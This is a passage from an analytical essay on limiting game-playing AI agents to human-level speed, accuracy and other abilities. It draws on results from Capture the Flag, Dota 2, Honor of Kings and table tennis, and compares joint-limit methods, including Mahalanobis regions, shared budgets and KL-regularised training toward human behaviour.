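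The researchers then ran tournaments with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. The players didn't know which of the others were agents and weren't allowed to communicate. Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The agents were also much better at tagging, except at long range.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to attempt a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
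| Average time to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

Each time starts when a nearby opponent comes into view, so it includes turning and aiming as well as reacting. The best fifth of the human players were not significantly faster than the rest, which suggests that something other than quick tagging made them better.

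Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much accuracy mattered by discarding some of the agents' tags. The opponents were scripted bots from the original game, set to the third of five skill levels. When accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, the agents' chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At roughly human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, but their winning margin in flags was similar.

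To slow the agents' responses, the researchers ignored a share of the agents' attempts to tag, so that a successful tag took longer. The win rate did not change at average response times up to 375 ms, but it dropped to 85% at 448 ms. The method stopped working when the researchers ignored more than 90% of attempts, so they never slowed the agents to the human average of 627 ms.

These tests probably understate the value of speed and accuracy. An agent that beats a mediocre bot every time can get considerably worse before it loses a game. Also, ignoring the agent's attempts to tag slows only its tagging, and it still sees, turns and dodges as quickly as before.

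### Impairing a finished agent or retraining it

The researchers impaired the agents after training had finished. An agent that learned to play with 80% accuracy will start fights it can win at that accuracy, and it will lose some of them when its accuracy is cut to 48%. With further training, it might learn to avoid those fights or attack from better positions. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore treat the impaired agents' results as a lower bound on what agents with these limits could achieve.

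In an invented example, an agent wins 95% of its games, 70% after an impairment, and 85% after retraining with the impairment still in place. Losing the ability lowers its win rate by 10 percentage points once it has adapted. The other 15 points of the initial drop came from using a strategy that no longer suited the agent.

An impaired agent that keeps winning can beat those opponents without the full ability. If it starts losing, the result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the missing ability or a strategy that no longer suits the agent. A designer who sets caps before training needs to test an agent retrained under those caps, since training will favor whatever works best within them. Retraining can even recover part of what is lost to a delay, because an agent with an old view of the game can keep track of its own actions since then and may learn to predict where everything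 is now.

DeepMind later trained agents that received every observation 267 ms late, which is four steps at 15 steps a second (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*). The 258 ms in the table is the time the original agents took to see an opponent, aim and attempt a tag, so the two figures aren't comparable. Adding the delay to that time gives about 525 ms, close to the human 559 ms. The delayed agents may have been faster than this if they learned to anticipate, but the post doesn't report their time.

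Intermediate players won 12% of their games against the delayed agents, and strong players won 21%. Testers assigned to find weaknesses won 30%. In the earlier study, two professional games testers won 25% against undelayed agents on changing maps, so the delay doesn't seem to have helped testers much. It may have helped ordinary players more. In the original tournaments, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only 5% of the time. Neither comparison is exact, because the post doesn't say whether the teams and conditions were the same.

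### Where the remaining advantage came from

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did, but they picked up, captured and returned flags more often. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that these agents had no advantage in tagging. If so, they must have won through something the delay didn't limit, such as finding their way through the maps or working with a teammate.

Two results from the 2018 study support this explanation. In a version of the game with no opponents to tag, pairs of undelayed agents scored 37 flags per match on unfamiliar maps, compared with 14 for pairs of scripted bots. Humans didn't take this test, so the result shows that the agents navigated and cooperated well, but not that they did so better than people.

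The professional testers provide more direct evidence. After six hours of playing the same undelayed agents on one complex map, they were winning consistently. They had drawn maps, studied the agents' preferred routes and talked to each other to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they lost most of the time again. Their reflexes presumably didn't change between the two tests, so a large part of the agents' advantage depended on how well each side knew the map.

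But the count of tags weights every tag equally, even though tagging someone about to score matters far more than tagging someone in an empty corridor. If humans made more of their tags at long range, as they did against the original agents, the agents could also have had an advantage in close fights over a flag despite equal totals.

### Were both limits ever applied together?

Jaderberg and colleagues impaired accuracy and response time in separate tests, and they never slowed the agents' responses to the human level. The 2019 post doesn't report the delayed agents' accuracy. Neither publication describes an agent limited to human speed and human accuracy at once. DeepMind's original announcement, however, gave the impression that the agents had been tested under both limits together. A commenter on Slashdot (2018) quoted it as claiming that the agents outperformed humans "even with human-comparable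 accuracy and reaction time".

This matters because an agent can pass both separate tests even if speed and accuracy are its only advantages. Imagine a duel in which two players take turns to shoot and the first hit wins. The faster player shoots first, and a coin toss decides if they are equally fast. If the agent has accuracy a, the human has accuracy h and the agent shoots first, then

chance that the agent wins = a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − h))

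The denominator allows for rounds in which both players miss and start again. If the human shoots first, the agent's chance is (1 − h) times as large, because the human must miss before the agent gets a shot. With the measured accuracies of 80% and 48%, the agent wins the following share of duels.

| | Agent faster | Equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy 80% | 89% | 68% |
| Agent's accuracy 48% | 66% | 50% |

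With either limit alone, the agent still wins about two thirds of duels. Its advantage disappears only when both limits apply. Somebody who ran only the tests with one limit might conclude that the agent had a better strategy, although the duel involves no strategy.

The real game is more complicated. An agent with equal speed and 80% accuracy would win about twice as many of these duels as its opponent, but the delayed agents' tag counts were comparable to people's. The agents may have become less accurate, or the long-range tags may have made up the difference. Either way, the tag counts are better evidence of an advantage outside tagging than the agents' success under each limit separately.

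DeepMind's comparison also used average human performance rather than the best. An agent that attempted tags after 559 ms with 48% accuracy would be average at tagging, so its advantage over people would have to come from other qualities. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of uncapped dimensions than about the effect of combining the best human levels in one agent.

### Reaction delays in *Dota 2* and *Honor of Kings*

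During development, OpenAI lengthened the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its team of agents for *Dota 2*, from about 80 ms. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gives the calculation of the original figure by OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The agents observed every fourth frame, so on average they saw an event 1.5 frames after it happened. They could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames, or 82.5 ms at 33 ms per frame.

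For a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised its agents' reaction time to a human-like 200 ms. It saw no evidence that this changed their play, and attributed their strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. The agents won the best-of-three match against a team at the 99.95th percentile, four of whose members had played professionally (OpenAI, 2018). They lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given them bad characters.

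Seeing no change in play is weaker evidence than comparing win rates before and after. It's also hard to separate teamwork from perception. Irpan (2018) points out that a separate neural network controlled each of the five characters and received the state of every unit its team could see, including teammates. If a teammate had just lost mana (the resource that spells use up) and one of its spells had become unavailable, the network could infer that the teammate had cast that spell. A human has to be looking at the right part of the screen to notice this.

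OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the agents had instant access to information but didn't think this meaningfully affected comparisons with human players (passage reproduced in kiiiiii123, 2020, *Paper 37*). If coordination was the agents' main strength, though, a reaction delay didn't remove the information that coordination mainly relied on.

OpenAI also did not limit how much its agents practiced. OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018, and won at OpenAI's own finals event in 2019. OpenAI attributed the difference to eight times as much training computation. By then the agents had about 45,000 years of game experience.

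Agents for *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game that also has teams of five, resemble people in both reaction time and action rate. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agents usually respond in 193 ms, with a 133 ms delay in observing and a 60 ms delay in acting. They average 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top professional players. Even so, Gao and colleagues write that Wukong, one of the leading agents, can easily beat high-level players.

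Gao and colleagues wanted agents about as good as high-level humans for an experiment on mixed teams, so they increased the observation delay to 200 ms and the action delay to 120 ms, for a total of 320 ms. They used the delay to reduce the agents' overall performance, not to copy human reaction time. If the agents needed this handicap, the usual limits had left them stronger than the people they were supposed to match.

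The source of that extra strength is unclear, because Gao and colleagues don't report win rates at different delays. Players with equal average APM can still differ greatly in APM during fights, as AlphaStar and its opponents did. The agents also received 8,599 numbers at each step describing the game's characters, monsters and buildings, including health, position and the time until each skill was ready again.

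### Faster contests without a human delay

Reaction time probably matters more in faster games. In the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, important exchanges push people to the limits of their reactions, and agents trained with fairly standard methods have beaten professionals when playing without a reaction delay. These wins don't show how well the agents would play with human reaction times.

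The same is true of Ace, a table tennis robot trained with reinforcement learning. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the robot's delay from perception to action as 20.2 ms, compared with roughly 230 ms for elite human players. In the extra 210 ms or so, a ball moving at 10 metres per second travels about 2.1 metres, on a table 2.74 metres long. Sony AI credits the short delay for the robot's quick reactions to awkward shots, such as balls that bounce off the net.

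Speed alone wasn't enough to make Ace better than everyone. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) announced a paper describing matches held in April 2025, in which Ace outperformed elite players but not professionals, although it already reacted about eleven times as fast as people. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won its first game against a professional in December 2025 and then beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26. These results show that Ace improved, but measuring how much it relies on speed would require retraining it with a delay of about 230 ms.

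### A crossed design

When a capped agent keeps winning, it may be combining the capped dimensions in a way people don't, or using an ability that isn't capped. A crossed design could separate these explanations by training agents with no caps, with each cap alone, and with all the caps together. The design also needs an agent whose limits all come from one real player. With two dimensions, speed and accuracy, that makes five conditions.

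| Limits during training | Possible sources of the remaining advantage |
|---|---|
| None | Speed, accuracy, their combination, other abilities |
| Human speed only | Accuracy, other abilities |
| Human accuracy only | Speed, other abilities |
| Speed of the fastest player, accuracy of the most accurate | Combination of the two, other abilities |
| Speed and accuracy of one player, who is also the opponent | Other abilities |

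Comparing the last two conditions addresses the conjunction problem. In the earlier example of Ana (150 ms, 80% accuracy) and Ben (210 ms, 96%), an agent with Ana's speed and Ben's accuracy wins 58% of simple duels against Ana and 96% against Ben. An agent with Ana's speed and accuracy wins 50% against her. If that agent beats her in 70% of real games, the extra 20 percentage points have to come from something other than its levels of speed and accuracy.

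That conclusion holds only if the agent copies Ana's speed-accuracy trade-off as well as her averages. Researchers would need to record how accurate she is at each speed and make the agent's accuracy vary in the same way. Otherwise, part of the advantage they attribute to other abilities would come from the agent's combination of speed and accuracy.

The sources of advantage may also depend on one another. Seeing the whole map helps more if a player can act quickly in several places, so limiting speed also makes vision less useful. The conditions that apply each cap alone can reveal this dependence between capped dimensions, but to detect it for an ability such as vision, researchers would have to cap that ability too.

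The number of conditions doubles with each capped dimension, so testing every combination of four caps would take 16 conditions, not counting agents that copy individual players. Each condition would need newly trained agents and about 360 games against people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a human win rate of 21% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Starting with every cap in place and removing them one at a time would take fewer conditions, but it would miss some of the interactions between caps.

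DeepMind's Capture the Flag experiments cover only part of this design. They include agents without limits, agents whose accuracy was reduced after training, and agents trained with a delay. The two publications report no agent trained with both reduced accuracy and a delay, and none with the speed and accuracy of an individual player. OpenAI changed only the reaction time of its *Dota 2* agents. The *Honor of Kings* agents had both a delay and a human-like average action rate, but Gao and colleagues didn't test these limits separately or base them on one person.

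## Ways to limit the combination instead of each quality

Designers who want to rule out the composite profile have to limit how the dimensions combine. One example for comparing the available methods is an agent at the 99th percentile on each of four dimensions, where every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.3. Only one person in 2,700 has a total as high as this agent's, and one in 68,000 matches it on every dimension.

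### Lower caps

The simplest repair keeps separate caps but lowers them until an agent that reaches them all has a human total. If z is the highest acceptable total, in standard deviations above average, solving the total-score formula for the level t on each of k dimensions gives

t = z · √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

Holding the total at the 99th percentile (z = 2.33) requires t = 1.60, which lowers each cap to about the 94.5th percentile. The formula corrects for the same effect that makes Robinette and McConville's composite bodies too tall.

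The lower caps rule out a lot of ordinary human performance. One person in 18 exceeds any given cap, and about 18% of people exceed at least one of the four. An agent under these caps can't be as fast as a fast person, even if it is poor at everything else. Even if the designer only wants to keep the total at the level of the best person alive, each cap has to be about 4.3 standard deviations above average, a level that more than 50,000 living people exceed.

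The right caps also depend on the correlation between dimensions. If the dimensions are actually independent, caps calculated for r = 0.3 allow a total that only one person in 1,500 reaches. Keeping the total at a human level also doesn't keep performance on every task at a human level. Only about one person in 1,450 matches the agent at the lower caps on all four dimensions, so the agent would still be exceptional at a task that depends on the weakest quality.

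Engineers and laboratory statisticians also adjust separate limits to allow for their combination, but they usually loosen them. Watts, Thompson and Harvey (2024), in *Confidence Intervals on Multivariate Normal Quantiles for Environmental Specification Development*, consider vibration along three axes. If the limit for each axis covers 90% of cases, all three together cover 73% when the axes are independent, and between 70% and 90% whatever the correlations. For the three to cover 90% together, each limit has to rise.

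Lucagbo and Mathew (2024), in *Nonparametric Rectangular Prediction Regions for Setting Reference Regions in Laboratory Medicine*, give a way to calculate such limits for medical tests. Their one-sided upper limits γ₁ to γₖ satisfy

P(X₁ ≤ γ₁, …, Xₖ ≤ γₖ) = 1 − α

where α is the share of healthy people who may exceed at least one limit. The procedure converts each measurement into a percentile, takes each person's highest percentile, and sets a common limit that a share 1 − α of those highest percentiles fall below.

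With α = 1%, this method puts the cap on each of the four dimensions at about the 99.7th percentile. Far fewer people exceed a cap, but only about one person in 40,000 equals the total of an agent that reaches all four. The method prevents false alarms about people, as a laboratory needs, but a designer who used it to limit an agent would make the conjunction problem worse.

### Trade-off curves and shared budgets

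A designer can make the agent give up some of one quality to get more of another, instead of lowering the caps. Speed and accuracy are the obvious candidates because people already trade them off. In the threshold model of decisions, the designer can fix v, the rate at which the agent collects evidence, and let the agent choose its own threshold. Any gain in speed would then reduce the agent's accuracy, as it does for a person.

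Artificial agents can show a similar trade-off without having it built in. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to judge which way a field of dots was moving. Agents trained with a higher discount rate, a setting that determines how much delayed rewards count, were more accurate. Changing the rate shifted the balance between speed and accuracy, but a designer still has to keep the whole speed-accuracy curve at a human level. The paper also cautions that a primate-like pattern of speed and accuracy can come from a decision process very different from a primate's.

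For pointing and clicking, a measure called throughput puts speed and precision on one scale. It is

throughput = log₂(D / W + 1) / T

where D is the distance to the target, T is the time the movement takes, and W is the width of the area in which about 96% of the clicks land. A person who clicks faster usually scatters the clicks more widely, so T falls and W rises.

MacKenzie and Isokoski (2008), in *Fitts' Throughput and the Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, had 18 people select targets with a mouse 5,400 times in total, with instructions that emphasised speed, accuracy or neither. The instructions significantly changed movement times and error rates, but not throughput. If throughput stays constant, a designer could cap it and leave the agent free to choose its speed. However, a small experiment that finds no significant difference can't show that there is none, and Olafsdottir and colleagues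 later found that throughput depends on how people approach the task.

A cap on throughput would have restrained AlphaStar at its peak, when it gave about eight precise commands a second. Suppose the cap is 5 bits per second and the targets are 300 pixels apart. At two commands a second, each movement can use 2.5 bits, so the clicks land within a width of about 64 pixels. At eight a second, each movement can use only 0.625 bits, so the clicks scatter over about 550 pixels and most would miss.

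A broader budget could cover all of an agent's behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving or memorising process task-relevant information at a similar rate, around 10 bits per second. The rate is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes each second. For typing, it is roughly characters per second times the entropy of each character, so ten characters a second at 1 bit each make 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder doesn't raise the rate because it doesn't change the text.

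Such a budget would avoid a weakness of APM, which counts pointless clicks as much as decisive ones. But 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and applying it to a game requires a model of which actions matter and how predictable they are. The rate also comes from separate tasks, so it doesn't show how one person divides attention between several at once.

Dimensions such as endurance and memory have no natural exchange rate. A designer could still limit the sum of the agent's levels, measured in standard deviations above average:

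x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≤ z · √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Capping the total across the four dimensions at the 99th percentile limits it to 6.4. The agent can score 1.60 on each dimension, which is the same profile that the lower caps allow, or it can specialise, which those caps prevent.

With no other limit, though, the agent could put all 6.4 into speed and probably be faster than anyone alive, so the designer has to keep the individual caps as well. If each cap stays at the 99th percentile, an agent that reaches two of them has 0.88 left for each of the other two dimensions, which is about the 81st percentile.

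The main fault of this budget is that it trades qualities against each other at arbitrary rates. No person can give up a standard deviation of memory to gain one of speed. An optimised agent will put its budget into whichever qualities the task rewards most, so its total can be within the human range even if no human has that combination of qualities.

### Regions that contain most people

A third method compares the whole profile with the profiles people actually have. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how the dimensions vary together:

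D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the agent's profile, μ is the average human profile, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the dimensions. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, makes common combinations count as closer to average than rare ones. If two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8, someone 2 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.4. Someone 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a D² of 22.5, because scores on strongly correlated dimensions seldom differ that much.

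If the levels follow the normal model, D² has a chi-squared distribution, and standard tables give the value below which any chosen share of people fall. The designer then requires the agent's D² to stay below that value. In two dimensions, the permitted region is an ellipse.

Laboratory medicine provides a precedent. Doctors usually compare each test result with a reference interval that contains the central 95% of healthy people. With two independent tests, only about 90% of healthy people fall inside both intervals. In 1970, Schoen and Brooks suggested replacing the two intervals with an ellipse when the tests are related.

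Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood measurements used to diagnose anaemia. Using a separate interval for each measurement flagged about 9.5% of healthy people when the correlation between the measurements was 0.3, and about 7.8% when it was 0.8. The Mahalanobis region, an ellipse that accounts for the correlation, was intended to flag 5%. Some people outside both intervals were inside the ellipse. The simulation included no sick patients and treated the Mahalanobis result as correct when scoring the other methods, so it doesn't show which method is better at detecting illness.

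*Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism* reports a study that applied the method to patients, assessing calcium and parathyroid hormone together because the body regulates them jointly. The study classified a person as abnormal if their D² exceeded 7.378, the value that 97.5% of a normal population would fall below.

For an agent at level t on k equally correlated dimensions, the distance is

D² = kt² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

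The agent's D², which measures its distance from the average, is the square of its total score. An agent at the 99th percentile on four dimensions has a D² of 11.4, which is outside the region that contains 95% of people (up to 9.5) but inside the one that contains 99% (up to 13.3). About 2% of people are further from the average than the agent, but only one in 2,700 has as high a total, because people can be unusual in many ways other than being good at everything.

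An agent can be unusual because it is weak. *Conservation of physiological dysregulation signatures of aging across primates* notes that the distance rises for values below the average as well as above it. Somebody at the 1st percentile on all four dimensions also has a D² of 11.4, so a 95% region would forbid a harmlessly weak agent along with the strong one.

Watts and colleagues point out that the standard regions all work outwards from the centre. They propose a one-sided alternative based on the share of the population that lies below a point on every dimension. For the agent at the 99th percentile on four dimensions, that share is about 96%. A designer could cap the share at, say, 90%, but an agent with record levels on three dimensions would then pass if it were worse than almost everyone on the fourth.

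The region has a more serious problem when there are many dimensions. People's D² averages the number of dimensions, because every individual strength and weakness adds to it. An agent at the 99th percentile on everything has no such unevenness, so its D² grows more slowly. With eight dimensions its D² is 14.0, which is inside the 95% region. With 20 it is only 16.2, and the agent would count as more typical than about 70% of people.

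A large region also allows extreme specialists. With 20 dimensions, the 99% region allows an agent to be 6.1 standard deviations above average on one dimension if its other levels are what the correlations predict from that one. Only about three or four people alive would reach that level. A designer who uses a Mahalanobis region therefore still needs a separate cap on each dimension, and probably a limit on the total.

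### Matching one real person

The conjunction problem suggests another requirement, that at least one real person equals or beats the agent on every dimension. If the agent's levels are a₁ to aₖ, scored so that higher is better, some person i must satisfy

xᵢ₁ ≥ a₁, xᵢ₂ ≥ a₂, …, xᵢₖ ≥ aₖ

In the population of Ana, Ben and Chloe, an agent with a reaction time of 220 milliseconds, 90% accuracy and 5 hours of endurance passes because Ben is at least as good on all three. An agent with 200 milliseconds, 82% and 4 hours fails because Ana isn't accurate enough to match it and Ben and Chloe are too slow.

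Economists use the same construction to judge how efficient firms are. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, study the free disposal hull, the set of all combinations of inputs and output that some observed firm equals or beats. This definition is based on the assumption that a firm able to produce a given amount could also produce less, or use more inputs to produce the same amount. The equivalent assumption for people is that someone who can react in 150 milliseconds could also react in 200.

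Unlike the other methods, this requirement guarantees that some real person can do at least as well as the agent on any task that depends only on the listed dimensions, provided more of each never hurts. This holds whether performance depends on the sum of the levels or on the lowest one, and the designer doesn't need a normal model, a correlation or an exchange rate.

The result depends on how many people have been measured, though. Nearly 120,000 people alive should match the agent at the 99th percentile on four dimensions, so it passes if the designer has measurements for everyone. In a sample the size of Iverson and Karr's 730 adults, the chance of finding at least one match is about 1%. A designer would need to measure about 200,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding one.

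Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate production frontiers. In the most favourable case that Daouia and colleagues consider, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of firms and k is the number of inputs plus one for the output. Halving the error takes four times as many firms when k is 2, 16 times as many when k is 4 and 256 times as many when k is 8. It takes even more if firms become sparse near the frontier, as people do near the limits of ability.

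A single unusual person can also move the limit a long way. Daouia and colleagues describe the free disposal hull as "very non-robust to extremes". A timing error in one person's record would be enough to permit a superhuman agent. They examine more robust versions that replace the maximum with a high quantile, so that a few extreme observations can lie beyond the estimated frontier. A limit on agents could similarly require a hundred matching people, or one in 100,000, instead of one.

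### Data for joint limits

| Limit | Condition with four dimensions, r = 0.3 | Is the agent at the 99th percentile on all four allowed? | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower caps | Each level at or below the 94.5th percentile | No | Each dimension, correlations |
| Shared budget | Levels add up to at most 6.4 | No | Each dimension, correlations, exchange rates |
| Mahalanobis region, 99% | D² at or below 13.3 | Yes | Averages, variances, correlations |
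| One real person | Somebody is at least as good on all four | Yes, if the designer finds a match | Complete profiles of very many people |

Capping each dimension separately requires the least data, and different people can supply the data for different dimensions. According to *Establishing the upper reference limit of Galectin-3 in healthy blood donors*, laboratory guidelines recommend using at least 120 people to estimate a 97.5th percentile without assuming a particular distribution, or at least 120 in each subgroup if age or sex makes a difference.

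Any joint limit requires the same people to take all the tests. The number of correlations grows from 6 for four dimensions to 190 for 20, and correlations measured in one group may not hold in another. *An objective metric of individual health and aging for population surveys* reports that a Mahalanobis measure of health needed separate averages and covariances for every population, which small studies couldn't estimate reliably. Professional players may likewise need a different joint limit from the general public.

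Estimates are poorest in the tails because so few people are there. Even for a single cap, only three of the 120 people are expected to be above the 97.5th percentile. To expect three people above the 99th percentile, the designer needs a sample of 300 for one dimension, about 200,000 for all four at once, and more than 11 million for eight at once. With fewer people, the designer has to extrapolate from the middle of the distribution to the extremes, where the pattern may not hold.

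Adding dimensions makes the joint distribution harder to estimate, even away from the tails. With ten levels per dimension, four dimensions give 10,000 possible combinations and eight give 100 million, so most combinations contain nobody from any realistic sample. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) says that estimating a joint distribution may become intractable for this reason, but that data with many dimensions often have a much simpler structure. This is partly true of human abilities, since a common factor explains much of the correlation among test scores, but a designer who relies on that factor is again trusting a model.

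Less data is enough when the goal is modest, such as setting limits on two or three measurements. In simulations by Lucagbo and Mathew, samples of 50 people were enough to set one-sided limits that covered close to the intended 95% of new cases. Setting limits was harder with real data. For a liver enzyme measured in 593 medical students, their two methods gave upper limits of 79 and 85 units per litre, while the limit used in practice is 55. Lucagbo and Mathew suspect that a few very high values raised the estimates.

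Small measurement errors also accumulate across dimensions. Linnet (1988), in *Influence of Sampling Variation and Analytical Errors*, studied a region built to contain 95% of healthy people on 20 measurements. If the standard deviation of each measurement rose by a quarter, the region contained only 54% of healthy people. A region based on careful laboratory tests of reaction time and accuracy could therefore classify nearly half of ordinary players as inhuman if their results vary a little more at home.

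### The case for keeping simple caps

One argument for separate caps is that people can check and explain them. DeepMind's software enforced its limits on AlphaStar by ignoring any action above the maximum. A Mahalanobis region instead applies to the agent's profile, which the designer knows only after measuring the agent over many games. If the agent has a D² of 14, there is no single action to block, and it isn't obvious which quality to reduce.

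Laboratory experience supports this reply. Lucagbo and Mathew write that elliptical regions are hard to interpret and don't show which test result is abnormal, and they quote Wellek as saying that such regions play only a marginal role in laboratory medicine. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan also say doctors need something easier to apply, and offer a pair of separate intervals, widened from 1.96 to about 2.45 standard deviations on either side of the average. At a correlation of 0.3, the wider intervals flagged fewer than 3% of healthy people but caught only 56% of those outside the ellipse.

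But an easily checked limit is useful only if it works. A designer can keep the caps simple and avoid most of the conjunction problem by taking them all from the same person. An agent under Ben's caps, for example, automatically meets the single-person requirement, and the designer has to measure only him.

The drawback is that the agent can't match Ana's speed or Chloe's endurance, even by giving up accuracy. A designer could let it use any one of the three profiles, as long as it keeps the same one throughout a task. Ben's levels also all have to come from the same sessions, because speed trades off against accuracy.

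## How training toward human behaviour limits combinations

With a Mahalanobis region or a shared budget, the designer can check an agent only after training it. Another method works during training, one decision at a time. The designer first trains a model, called the human policy, to predict what people would do in each situation. The designer then trains a human-regularised agent, which earns reward but is penalised for behaving differently from the human policy.

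This method doesn't need a list of dimensions, because any quality that affects what people do can influence the human policy through the records, even if no designer has named it. Earlier sections compared people's levels on each dimension across a population, whereas a human policy describes how often people take each action.

### From records to a trained agent

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars this way. Their records are nine-second traffic clips published by the self-driving car company Waymo. In each clip an expert drove Waymo's car by hand, and the researchers used only that car's path because it had the cleanest data. They worked out the driver's action every tenth of a second from the change in the car's position and heading, and paired it with an observation of 1,124 numbers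 describing the car, up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and nearby pieces of road. Two hundred clips make half an hour of driving.

They then trained the human policy τ to minimise

−Σ ln τ(a | o)

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. An action adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the records. After this step the researchers froze the human policy.

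Finally, they trained the agent from scratch by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between its policy and the human policy. The penalty applies in whatever situations the agent reaches, including those that no recorded driver was in, where the human policy is extrapolating.

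A designer can also apply the penalty when the agent chooses its move, without further training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* for several games, including chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously. They wanted agents that play well and also play like people. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty, but they note that it was meant to help the agent explore and to preserve a variety of strategies.

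### The best policy for one decision

For a single decision, the agent's policy π should maximise

Σ π(a) · r(a) − b · KL(π‖τ)

where

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and π(a) and τ(a) are the probabilities of that action under the agent's policy and the human policy. The coefficient b is the reward the agent gives up for each nat of divergence.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore equal the same number c for every action:

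r(a) − b · (ln(π(a) / τ(a)) + 1) = c

Solving for the logarithm gives

ln π(a) = ln τ(a) + r(a)/b + constant

and taking exponentials gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(r(a)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(r(a)/b) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the human probabilities, raises those of well-rewarded actions, and rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.

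Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets there without calculus. If π* is the policy in the formula, the objective for any policy π equals

b · ln Z − b · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Dymetman traces the result to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) in control theory and to Ziebart (2010) in reinforcement learning. Researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered much of it.

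For any two actions, each extra b of reward multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded action by e, about 2.7. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) show in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the same form holds for a series of decisions, with an action's long-run value (future rewards minus future penalties) replacing its immediate reward.

### Speed and accuracy in a worked example

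Suppose every action is either fast or slow and either accurate or inaccurate. The first row of the table gives invented frequencies for people. The second row describes an agent that is fast as often as people are and accurate as often as people are. In the last three rows, the agent follows the formula and earns a reward of 1 for each action that is both fast and accurate, and 0 for any other action. Percentages are rounded.

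| Policy | Fast, accurate | Fast, inaccurate | Slow, accurate | Slow, inaccurate | All fast | All accurate | KL from human policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 38% | 38% | 22% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Agent with human totals | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 1.80 |
| Trained, b = 1 | 5% | 37% | 37% | 21% | 42% | 42% | 0.02 |
| Trained, b = 0.5 | 13% | 34% | 34% | 20% | 47% | 47% | 0.14 |
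| Trained, b = 0.25 | 53% | 18% | 18% | 11% | 71% | 71% | 1.38 |

Limits on average speed and average accuracy can't distinguish the first two rows, because both marginal distributions are identical. But only one in twenty of the human fast actions is accurate, while all of the agent's are. The KL divergence registers this:

0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.02) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.22) = 1.80

If the designer penalised speed and accuracy separately, the agent would incur no penalty. Penalising the whole policy's divergence from human behaviour limits the combination, because the size of the penalty depends on how often humans are both fast and accurate.

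At b = 0.25, the agent with human totals would get 0.40 in reward but incur 0.45 in penalties. An exact imitation of people does better, with 0.02 in reward and no penalties, so training wouldn't produce the agent with human totals. The agent that training does produce takes actions that are both fast and accurate even more often, and it is also faster and more accurate overall than people. A designer who wants to keep overall speed and accuracy at human levels still needs a limit on each.

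The penalty also depends on whether the human policy captures how often behaviours occur together. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy gives separate probabilities for moving forward, moving sideways and turning, and multiplies them. If a model handled speed and accuracy that way, it would estimate that people are both fast and accurate 16% of the time (40% of 40%) instead of 2%. At b = 1, an agent free to combine the two would then do so 34% of the time, compared with 5% under the correct human policy. The simplification probably matters less in driving. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and the observation includes the car's speed, so the model can still learn that people turn less sharply when they are already going fast.

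### What the penalty allows

The coefficient b sets a price for inhuman behaviour, and the agent pays it whenever the reward is high enough. To make a rewarded action worth taking half of the time, its reward has to exceed that of the alternatives by

b · ln((1 − p) / p)

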